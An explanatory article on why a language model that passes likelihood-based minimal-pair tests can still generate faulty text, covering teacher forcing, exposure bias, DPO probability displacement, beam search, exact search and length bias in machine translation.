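# Scoring a reference output versus generating one: what likelihood tests show about what a language model produces

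## What is the difference between scoring a text and generating one?

A language model is a computer program that computes how probable a piece of text is. Scoring a text means giving the model the finished text and reading off the probability it assigns. Generating a text means giving the model only a beginning, such as a question or a sentence to translate, and letting it produce the rest piece by piece. Chatbots and translation systems generate text, but many of the tests that researchers run on them use only scoring, in which the tester supplies a correct text and a faulty one and checks which gets the higher probability. A model can do well on such a test and still write faulty text, and sometimes a model does poorly on the test but writes correct text.

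### Tokens and the chain rule

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A separate program first splits the text into these units, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Designers choose how finely to split it. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) compared English-to-German translation systems. One produced German from a vocabulary of 91,000 words and word fragments, while two others spelled it out from a vocabulary of 302 characters. The examples below treat every word as one token.

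The prefix is the text so far. For any prefix, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the prefix "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. With "all" added to the prefix, the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77.

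To get from single tokens to whole texts one needs the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar reads "given". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and this is the form in which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, define the score of an output:

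log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here is the sum for the continuation "all the fish". The first two probabilities come from Jurafsky and Martin, and the third is invented to complete the example.

| Prefix | Next token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| So long and thanks for | all | 0.44 | −0.82 |
| So long and thanks for all | the | 0.77 | −0.26 |
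| So long and thanks for all the | fish | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The logarithms add up to −1.19, which is the logarithm of 0.305, the product of the three probabilities. Practitioners work with the sum because the product for a long text is so small that a computer would round it to zero. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. Adding a token never raises the sum, so long texts tend to score lower than short ones whatever their quality. Some testers therefore divide the sum by the text's length, as Sennrich did.

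### Two ways of running the same model

To score a text, the tester feeds all of it to the model. At each position, the model computes a next-token distribution from the preceding tokens, and the scoring program looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Even if another token had a higher probability, the model uses the text's token when it computes the next distribution. Because every token is known in advance, the model can process all positions at once. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, a mask keeps each position from drawing on later tokens, and a single pass over the text produces all the probabilities needed for the score.

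Teacher forcing means feeding a model the earlier tokens of a reference (a text, usually written by a person, that counts as the correct output), regardless of what the model would have written itself. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trace the term to Williams and Zipser's work in 1989. Developers usually train language models this way too, adjusting the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each reference token given the reference tokens before it. A scoring test therefore examines a model under its training conditions, with a prefix that someone else wrote.

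Free generation starts from the prompt or the source sentence alone. The model computes a distribution, the program chooses one token and appends it to the prefix, and the model computes the next distribution from the longer prefix. This repeats until the program chooses an end marker or reaches a length limit. Generation is slower than scoring because it is sequential: the model can't compute the tenth distribution until the program has chosen the ninth token. An early choice also affects every later distribution. If the program picks "the" after "So long and thanks for", all later distributions are conditioned on text that begins "So long and thanks for the", and the 0.77 in the table is never used.

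Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that debates about language models often conflate scoring a text with generating one, although each has its own ways of failing. The mismatch between the two is called exposure bias. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes it as the difference between training, when the model always sees the correct previous tokens, and later use, when it has to rely on its own predictions.

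The model supplies only probabilities, so a further procedure has to turn them into one output. That procedure is decoding, and three kinds matter here:

- Greedy choice takes the most probable next token at every step.
- Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at every step and drops the rest.
- Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so that "your" would follow "So long and thanks for" in about 15 runs out of 100.

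Developers often alter the distribution before they sample from it. They may cut off the least probable tokens, or set a "temperature" below 1, which shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that lowering the temperature towards 0 turns sampling into greedy choice, while a temperature of 1 leaves the distribution as the model computed it. Unmodified sampling means sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens cut off.

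### What a scoring test looks like

A much-used English example goes back to Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, who wanted to know whether the neural networks of the time had learned that a verb agrees with its subject. Their sentence was "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The subject, "keys", is plural, but the noun nearest to the verb is "cabinet", which is singular. A model that had merely picked up the habit of matching the verb to the latest noun would favour "is". A tester therefore scores two sentences:

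- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

A likelihood test pairs a reference sentence with a contrastive variant, a copy with one specific error added. If the subject is plural, a model that has learned the agreement rule should assign a higher probability to the plural verb than to the singular one, according to *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020). If it does, it passes the item, and its accuracy is the share of items it passes.

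The first five words are the same in both sentences, so they add the same amount to both sums and cancel. Some testers then compare only the two verbs. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, give the usual score for such an item as 1 if P(are | The keys to the cabinet) is greater than P(is | The keys to the cabinet), and 0 otherwise. Others sum over the whole sentence, which also counts the words "on the table", conditioned on "are" in one case and "is" in the other.

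A tester could learn little about grammar from a single sentence's score, because a sentence's probability also depends on what the sentence is about. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) formally model a sentence as the result of two steps. A writer has a message m, with probability P(m), and then either words it correctly or, with a small probability ε, makes a mistake. Under some simplifying assumptions, the log-probability of the correct sentence is roughly log P(m), and that of a variant with one mistake is roughly log P(m) + log ε plus a constant. Subtracting one from the other cancels log P(m) and leaves only the terms for the mistake.

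When two sentences convey different messages, comparing their probabilities can give the wrong answer about which is grammatical. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. The two English models that Hu and colleagues tested gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of standard pairs. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences, the scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly, reaching at most 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Adjusting the scores for length or word frequency did not raise the result above 0.75.

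Translation researchers adopted the method but also conditioned every probability on the source sentence. Sennrich took 22,191 English sentences with their German reference translations and used a program to introduce errors into the translations by simple rules, such as giving a determiner the wrong gender, giving a verb the wrong number, or adding or deleting a negation. This produced about 97,000 pairs. Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) specify in *Why Self-Attention?* that when a test set has several variants of one reference, the reference must score higher than all of them.

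### Why testers use them

One reason to score text rather than generate it is that scoring takes less work. The model doesn't have to generate anything, and programs can make the test items from existing text. Linzen and colleagues extracted about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia and set aside 1.21 million for testing, enough to cover rare constructions. Anyone can also rerun such a test and get the same answer.

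Scoring also isolates one phenomenon, which overall quality measures cannot do. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality at the time, counts how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference. Tang and colleagues compared two translation systems with almost equal BLEU scores, 25.1 and 25.2. The first scored 95.1% on agreement between subjects and verbs more than ten words apart, while the second scored 84.9%.

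Free text is also hard to judge automatically. A sentence can have many correct translations, and a program that looks for one particular word will mark some of them as wrong. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Guillou and Hardmeier that found substantial disagreement between automatic pronoun measures and human judges. Free output may also omit what is being tested. One of Sennrich's items concerns "the comedy show that taught us serious lessons". The system's own translation left out the verb "taught", so there was no verb agreement to judge. The scoring test still gave a result because it supplied the verb.

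To answer a direct question about whether a sentence is grammatical, a model must also have learned what "grammatical" means. Hu and colleagues argue that such questions therefore underestimate what models have learned about grammar. Scoring avoids this problem, but the tester needs to see the model's probabilities, and Welleck and colleagues note that commercial providers increasingly withhold next-token distributions.

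### What the score means

The probability that scoring computes for a text is exactly the chance of drawing that text by unmodified sampling, because both procedures multiply the same next-token probabilities along the same prefixes. Welleck and colleagues point out that sampling token by token is mathematically equivalent to drawing a whole sequence from the model. In the example above, about 305 of every 1,000 sampled continuations of "So long and thanks for" would begin with "all the fish".

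A model can find the correct verb more probable than one wrong alternative and still often write a wrong verb. Newman and colleagues give a toy example with "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose that only four verb forms can follow: "are" with a probability of 0.60, "is" with 0.05, "exist" with 0.10 and "exists" with 0.25. These numbers are invented to fit their description. The model gets full marks on a test that compares only "are" and "is", but sampling from it produces a wrong verb 30% of the time, mostly "exists", which the test doesn't include.

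The two statements differ more for longer texts. Suppose a 20-token reference has a log-probability of −40, an average of −2 per token, and a contrastive variant has −43. The reference is about 20 times as probable as the variant, so the model passes the test comfortably. But the reference's probability is only about four in a billion billion, so unmodified sampling would practically never produce either text. Nearly all of the probability is on other texts, and the comparison doesn't show whether those contain the error.

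The people who build these tests have acknowledged this limit from early on. Sennrich wrote that the comparison "makes no statement about the most probable translation", and Müller and colleagues wrote that it shows only whether the reference is more probable than a contrastive variant. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026), which compares a model's scores for three case forms of a noun, still includes the caveat, noting that accuracy measured this way may leave out the model's most probable token.

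## Why can a model prefer the right output to the wrong one and still write something else?

When a model passes a scoring test, it has assigned the reference a higher probability than a contrastive variant. Three things can keep that preference from showing up in what the model writes. Some text outside the test may be more probable than both. The reference may be only slightly more probable than the variant. And the model may word the text leading up to the critical word differently from the reference, which can change its odds of getting that word right.

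### A more probable output outside the test

The German word for "it" is "er", "sie" or "es", depending on the gender of the noun it replaces. One item in the pronoun test by Müller and colleagues is "It could get tangled in your hair", said of a bat. The German word for bat is feminine, so the reference begins with "Sie", and the two contrastive variants begin with "Er" and "Es". Suppose a model divides its probability as follows, where both the probabilities and the differently worded translation are hypothetical.

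| Output | Pronoun | In the test? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen (reference) | right | yes | 0.20 |
| Er könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen | wrong | yes | 0.10 |
| Es könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen | wrong | yes | 0.05 |
| Es kann sich in deinen Haaren verheddern | wrong | no | 0.30 |
| All other outputs, each with little probability | mixed | no | 0.35 |

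The reference scores higher than both variants, so the model passes. But the model's most probable output has the wrong pronoun, and a decoding procedure that looks for the most probable output will return that output if it succeeds. Sampling produces the reference 20% of the time and a wrong pronoun at least 45% of the time. The pronoun is right between 20% and 55% of the time, depending on the outputs in the last row.

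In real translation systems, the last row is usually much bigger. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 translations per sentence from an English-to-French model, and together these covered only 24.9% of the probability. The five outputs of a beam search covered 14.6%. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports that for 46.7% of the English-to-German news sentences it tested, 1,000 samples gave 1,000 different translations. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) links the spread of probability to the ambiguity of the task, and finds the problem milder in grammar correction than in translation.

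Probability is spread over so many possible outputs that even the most probable one is rarely sampled. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, considers a model whose most probable token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. After seven steps, the text made up of those tokens has a probability of only about 0.004, although no other seven-token text is more probable.

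Chat models spread their probability over fewer texts than base models do. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens per step. Alignment tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, cut it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 2 amounts to about a million equally probable texts, and a factor of 1.2 to about 38. A chat model may therefore have fewer plausible alternatives to a human-written reference, but each alternative can be much more probable.

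Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, can leave a model that prefers the right output to the wrong one but writes something else. DPO takes pairs of responses to a prompt, one marked as preferred, and adjusts the model to widen the gap between their log-probabilities. The gap can widen while both responses become less probable, as long as the probability of the dispreferred one falls by a larger factor. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single prompt that called for a one-token answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. A scoring test of "No" against "Never" would have shown a wider margin than before training.

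They explain this by how the model scores a token, which is to multiply a vector for the context with a vector for the token. This training pushes the context vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, much of what their vectors share cancels out. Tokens whose vectors point in the remaining direction then score higher, and some of them mean the opposite of "No".

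The same thing happened with whole responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on pairs of its own responses to make it refuse unsafe requests more often. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because training moved probability from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes the general outcome as the model coming to favour responses that are "neither chosen nor rejected".

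### Probability divided among paraphrases

Sometimes a reference output loses probability to other outputs that mean the same thing, which is harmless. When the same researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were "yes" in lower case and versions with a space in front.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this effect after the different wordings, or "surface forms", that compete for a fixed total of probability. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada". But when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. GPT-3 could still have answered correctly when generating an answer, since "USA", "United States" and "United States of America" all add to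 the chance of a correct answer.

A low probability for one reference therefore doesn't show that correct outputs are rare. In the bat example, if every output in the last row had the right pronoun, sampling would get it right 55% of the time, although the reference accounts for only 20%. Ott and colleagues found that their English-to-French model gave human references much lower probabilities than its own beam search outputs. Yet professional translators who compared the two without knowing which was which preferred the model's version in 46.4% of cases and the reference in 42.0%. (For English to German they preferred the reference 80% of the time, so a low score for the reference is no sign of quality either.)

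*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how much unlisted paraphrases can matter in multiple-choice questions. Paraphrases cannot change which option wins if the probability left over for unlisted answers is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45. In the bat example, the leftover is 0.65 and the gap is 0.10, so paraphrases could change the winner.

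A model can put nearly all of its probability on outputs other than the ones being compared. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the models put on average 0% of their probability on the answer options when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options, and 67% once it listed the options. Adding the question raised the share by only about 3 percentage points, but raised accuracy by about 12. So the question mostly changed how the options ranked against each other. A scoring test measures only that ranking, whereas generation also depends on the options' total probability.

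### A narrow win counts as much as a wide one

Suppose only two continuations are possible, one right and one wrong. A model passes a likelihood test if it gives the right one the higher probability, whether that probability is 0.51 or 0.99, but sampling produces the wrong one 49% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. A model that gives the right continuation 0.51 on every item scores 100%, and one that gives it 0.49 scores 0%, even though their sampled outputs would be hard to tell apart.

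Greedy decoding always picks an option with probability 0.51, so the margin matters less here, at least after the prefix used in the test. A slightly different prefix could make another option more probable.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) formally set out requirements for a measure of generation. One is that if a model behaves like generator A half the time and like generator B the other half, its score should be the average of their scores. Pass-or-fail ranking breaks this rule. Suppose A gives the right output a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3, with the wrong output getting the rest. A passes and B fails, so their average score is 0.5. But the mixture gives the right output a probability of 0.6, so it passes and scores 1.

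They prove that only the "win rate" and its variants meet all their requirements. To compute a win rate, one draws outputs from the model and averages how likely a judge is to prefer them to a competitor's. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a model passes, doesn't qualify, because the model might hardly ever write either text. Their proof is about human preferences, but the objection also applies to grammar and translation pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) studies ranking accuracy in detail but explicitly does not recommend it as a measure of model quality.

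### One prefix out of many

Everything so far would be true even if the model always reached the critical word by the reference's route. In free generation it often doesn't. The chance that it chooses correctly is then an average over all the prefixes it might have written by that point, each weighted by its probability:

P(correct) = Σ P(prefix) × P(correct | prefix)

The symbol Σ means that one adds up the products for all prefixes. A scoring test looks at a single term of this sum, the one for the reference's prefix, and ignores its weight. Take a hypothetical model with just two ways of wording the part before a pronoun:

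| Prefix | Chance that the model writes it | Chance of the right pronoun after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference's wording | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| The model's own wording | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.35 |

After the reference's wording, the model gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, so it passes the test. In free generation, however, it uses that wording only 10% of the time. After other wording, the right pronoun's probability is 0.3, so the model gets the pronoun right 35% of the time overall. If the 0.3 were 0.95, the model would be right 93.5% of the time, more often than the test suggests, but its test score would be the same. The row for the reference alone shows only that the model is right between 8% and 98% of the time.

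The correct output can also depend on the prefix. In German, if "car" has been translated as "das Auto", the pronoun that refers to it must be "es", but after "der Wagen" it must be "er". If the model would have chosen the other noun, the correct pronoun in its own translation differs from the one in the test. Müller and colleagues noted in 2018 that their test supplies the reference's context, and left open how much performance drops when the model has to produce that context itself.

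How much the prefix matters varies from token to token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that most likely substitutions change only the surface of a text, while a few "forking tokens" change its outcome. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows what such a fork can look like in three school maths problems. In one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using greedy decoding, wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, left the birthday host out of the count and got the wrong answer. When the researchers damped a component that favours common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer. "Invited" had already been among the unmodified model's top three choices. Because the damping also changed the model, these examples don't isolate the effect of the prefix. Still, a scoring test whose reference contained "invited" would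 not have followed the unmodified model's path.

A prefix can also change the whole distribution that follows. Yang and colleagues found that a short opening in the style of a chat assistant made a model without alignment tuning much more predictable, and that unexpected text partway through a response could raise the branching factor again.

### Words after the point of difference

When a test scores whole sentences, the words after the error can decide the result. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) gives the model "The teacher" and compares "is good." with "are good." Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.2 and "are" 0.3, but "good" has a probability of 0.10 after "is" and 0.02 after "are". Ignoring the full stop, the correct ending scores 0.020 and the faulty one 0.006, so the model passes. But when generating, the model picks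 the verb first, so it would write "are" more often than "is". A comparison of the verbs alone would have shown this preference.

Length causes a related problem when the variant leaves something out. Suppose a ten-token reference has a log-probability of −20, and a variant that omits a clause has six tokens and a log-probability of −15. The variant has the higher total, but the reference has the higher average per token (−2.0 against −2.5). *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a grammar test for Romanian, notes that adjusting scores for length or word frequency can change the results of pair tests. An adjusted score may well be a fairer measure of grammar, but it no longer measures how often the model would write the text. Unmodified sampling would produce the incomplete variant about 150 times as often as the reference.

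### What a passed test implies

If the tester used unadjusted sums, three conclusions follow from a pass:

- Unmodified sampling produces the reference more often than the contrastive variant.
- The variant isn't the model's most probable output. (Beam search may still return it if it has dropped the reference along the way.)
- If the two texts differ in one token and the tester compared only that token, greedy choice won't pick the wrong one directly after that prefix.

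These do not follow:

- The reference is the model's most probable output.
- The model usually writes the reference, or any other correct output.
- The error in the variant is rare in the model's output.
- A model that passes more items makes fewer errors when it generates.

A pass supports a claim about the model's output only if the model's own wording resembles the reference, so that the prefix in the test represents most of what the model would write. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measure this resemblance by the difference in average log-probability per token between the model's own translation and the higher-scoring text of the test pair. For a standard English-to-German model, the difference was about 1.3 with human references and 0.3 with references from other translation programs, so human references were a worse guide to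 what the model would write. Vamvas and Sennrich also ask that the tester have independent grounds for expecting the error.

The margin must also be large as a difference in probability, not merely as a ratio, and there must be no strong rival outside the test. Such a rival can sometimes be ruled out without a search, because no unlisted text can outrank the reference if the reference's probability exceeds the total probability of all unlisted texts. That will rarely hold for a whole translated sentence, but it often could for a choice between two verb forms after a fixed prefix. The guarantee then covers only that choice after that prefix. If similar prefixes make up 90% of the cases in free generation, and the right form follows them 95% of the time, the model gets at least 85.5% of all cases right, whatever it does in the rest.

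## What part does beam search play?

A model can pass a scoring test and still produce the tested error because the decoding procedure missed the text to which the model assigns the highest probability. Beam search, for years the standard procedure in machine translation, often misses that text, but the translations are usually better as a result.

### Beam search on a small tree

Suppose that every text consists of two tokens, with these invented probabilities:

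| First token | Second token | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| a (0.6) | c (0.5) | 0.30 |
| a (0.6) | d (0.5) | 0.30 |
| b (0.4) | c (0.9) | 0.36 |
| b (0.4) | d (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy search picks "a" because its probability is 0.6 and that of "b" is 0.4, and it produces a text with probability 0.30. It misses the most probable text, "b c", because it doesn't evaluate what comes after "b". According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, the primary drawback of greedy search is that it can miss probable words that come only after a less probable one.

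Beam search with a width of 2 goes as follows:

1. Score all first tokens and keep the best two, "a" (0.6) and "b" (0.4).
2. Extend both with every possible second token, which gives the four texts in the table.
3. Keep the best two of the four, "b c" (0.36) and one of the texts that begin with "a" (0.30).
4. Both texts are complete, so return the better one, "b c".

For longer texts, steps 2 and 3 repeat. The program keeps a text that has reached its end marker on the list with its score but stops extending it. A width of 2 was certain to work here because there were only two first tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a beam of 100 drops nearly all of them at the first step, and any of the dropped tokens could have led to the best text. In practice, according to Xiao and Zhu, widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough for good output from a large language model.

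### Telling a search error from a model error

When a system returns a faulty translation, a developer can score that translation and the reference with the same model. If the reference scores higher, the decoder made a search error, because it failed to return a more probable text. If the reference scores lower, a better search would not have returned it. In that case, if the output is also the worse text, the fault is a model error. The check works only if it uses the scores that the search was meant to maximise, including any adjustment for length.

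Suppose the reference in the tree is "b c" and greedy choice returns "a c". The model gives the reference a probability of 0.36 and the output 0.30, so this is a search error. If the reference is "b d" instead, its probability is 0.04, and the model scores its own output higher. Greedy choice has still made a search error, since it missed "b c", but the check can't detect it because it compares only the reference and the output.

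*Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that Ott and colleagues considered beam search effective because their model assigned its outputs higher probability than human references. This comparison can miss search errors. Counting them all requires knowing the model's most probable output for every sentence.

### Finding the most probable output

Scoring every possible translation is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search method that skips most of them and is still guaranteed to find the one the model scores highest.

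Their method relies on the fact that a text can only become less probable as it grows. Once a prefix is less probable than some complete text, all of its continuations are too, so the program can skip them. The program first runs an ordinary beam search and uses the score of the result as a floor. It then searches depth-first, following one branch to the end before backing up to try the next. It abandons any prefix that scores below the floor, and it raises the floor whenever it finds a more probable complete text. When no branches remain, the best text found so far is the most probable one.

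On the tree, the program might start with a floor of 0.30 from greedy choice. It explores "a" and finds nothing better, then explores "b" and raises the floor to 0.36. If "b" had started at 0.25 instead of 0.4, the program could have skipped everything after it.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 English news sentences with a standard transformer that translates into German. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with the reference from 0 to 100 and penalizes outputs that are too short.

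| Decoding | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

A beam width of 100 took ten times as long as a width of 10 and still missed the most probable output for 53.6% of the sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was the empty translation, an end marker with nothing before it. Exact search returned these empty translations, and BLEU fell sharply. The system had been usable only because beam search often missed the most probable output, so it needed what Stahlberg and Byrne call "just the right amount of beam search errors".

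Other networks had the same problem to different degrees. The empty translation scored highest for 47.7% of the sentences with an older recurrent network, and for 25.8% with a larger, carefully tuned transformer. The larger model also had fewer search errors (32.1% at a beam width of 10) and a higher BLEU score (31.7).

### Why short texts win

A model can rank an empty translation first even when it gives that translation a low probability. Suppose it gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 as the first token, and gives each of the 20 tokens of a good translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation's total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is lower than the empty one's. Yet sampling from this model would produce an empty translation only about once in a thousand runs.

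This gets worse as sentences get longer. At 40 tokens, the good translation has a probability of only about 0.0000006. The empty translation's probability doesn't fall as fast, so it can become the more probable of the two. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found that a Chinese-to-English model gave the empty translation less probability for longer sentences, but that the decline was moderate rather than exponential. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the empty translation ranked first for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. This advantage of short outputs is called length bias.

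A better search can give worse translations. The end marker is rarely among the ten most probable first tokens, so a narrow beam usually drops the empty translation at the first step. A very wide beam can keep it. Its score then stays fixed while the unfinished translations lose probability with every token, until the empty translation ranks first. A wider beam favors translations that stop too early in the same way.

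Translation researchers had noticed the symptom before they knew how often the empty translation ranked first. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reported that quality peaked at a certain width, from 4 for Czech to English up to about 30 for English to Romanian, and fell beyond it in almost all cases. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, gave the effect its name and put the usual turning point at a width of 5. (Wide beams also have a link to hallucinated translations, which a later section takes up.)

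### Correcting for length

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens. In the example above, the empty translation has only one token, so its score stays at −6.9. The good translation's score rises from about −7.1 to −0.36, which is now much higher than the empty translation's.

In Koehn and Knowles's tests, normalisation raised the best attainable quality in five of eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in nearly all of them, but even wider beams made the output worse again. Stahlberg and Byrne adapted their exact search to normalised scores. The simple rule for abandoning prefixes no longer holds for these scores, because they can rise as a text grows. On the sentences they could test, exact search reached a BLEU score of 36.4 with normalisation and 27.2 without it, while plain beam search of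 width 10 scored 37.0.

Forbidding translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence eliminated the empty ones, but many outputs were still only 30% to 50% of the source length. So the model was biased towards short translations in general, not just empty ones.

Exact search did much better when it was restricted to translations of a suitable length. It scored 37.0, the same as beam search, when limited to the length of the beam search output, and 37.9 when limited to the length of the reference. These figures cover only the 48.3% of sentences for which the search finished within a day. Those were probably the easier ones, since beam search scored only 30.3 on the full set. At these lengths, the most probable translation was good, and the search errors of beam search did little harm. This is reassuring for scoring tests in which the reference and the contrastive variant are equally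 long.

### Is the model at fault, or the aim?

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model. In their view, a system that ranks an empty output above every translation has failed to learn that a translation must convey what the source says. They considered length normalisation a heuristic that does not fix this failure.

Eikema and Aziz drew a different conclusion in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* ("MAP decoding" means seeking the most probable output). When probability is spread over thousands of translations, the most probable one is a poor guide to the rest, so they judged the models by samples instead. The samples resembled human translations fairly well in length and choice of words, while beam search outputs were mostly too short. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test sentences had at least one empty translation among 1,000 samples, and those sentences had 1.2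 on average. On this reading, the low probability the model gives to empty translations is mostly accurate, and the mistake is to search for the single most probable text.

Decoding can aim for something other than the most probable output. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021) says that both the models and the search "ignore the relevant metrics", and explores decoding that optimises a quality measure directly. Eikema and Aziz used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it is not chosen. They used 30 samples and measured similarity with METEOR, which, unlike BLEU, is well defined for single sentences. Over six translation directions, the method scored 28.8 against 28.6 for beam search. It did better where training data was scarce, but from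 English to German it scored 31.5 against beam search's 34.9.

The results also point to a problem with the model itself. A single sample from English to German scored only 20.5, far below beam search, so the model gave much of its probability to mediocre translations.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless text as its most probable output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and some fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 useless texts instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But if the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, there might be 2¹⁰⁰ equally good answers. Each is so improbable that one bad example in a trillion is enough to make a useless text the most probable output. Sampling from a model that has learned these frequencies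 exactly will produce a useless text about once in a trillion samples, but an exact search for the most probable output will return one every time.

A decoding procedure can also hide faults that are common in the model's distribution, as well as bring out one that is almost never there. In another of their examples, the training texts are 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelt. Samples from a perfect model contain ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But the most probable story has none, so a decoder that finds it would hide the misspellings.

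If the trouble comes from the number of valid answers, it should disappear in tasks that have few. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar tested this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* by using the same kind of transformer for translation and grammar correction. In translation, quality peaked at a beam width of 4, and even a width of 500 missed the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences. In grammar correction, they saw no search errors beyond a width of 10 and no drop in quality. The best correction alone held about 40% of the probability on average. The architecture alone therefore can't be the cause, but this doesn't settle how much of the length bias in translation is due to model error.

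Beam search produces good text even though it is poor at finding the most probable output. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) proposes that it does so by favouring text in which surprisal, the negative log-probability of each token, is spread evenly. Psycholinguists have suggested that people prefer such sentences. Beam search favours them because it drops any text that takes a very improbable step, even if later steps would make up for it. The empty translation is the extreme case, because it consists of a single very improbable step. When Meister and colleagues added a penalty for uneven surprisal, exact search performed about as well as beam search. In translation, evenness also correlated strongly with BLEU.

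### Exact search on later language models

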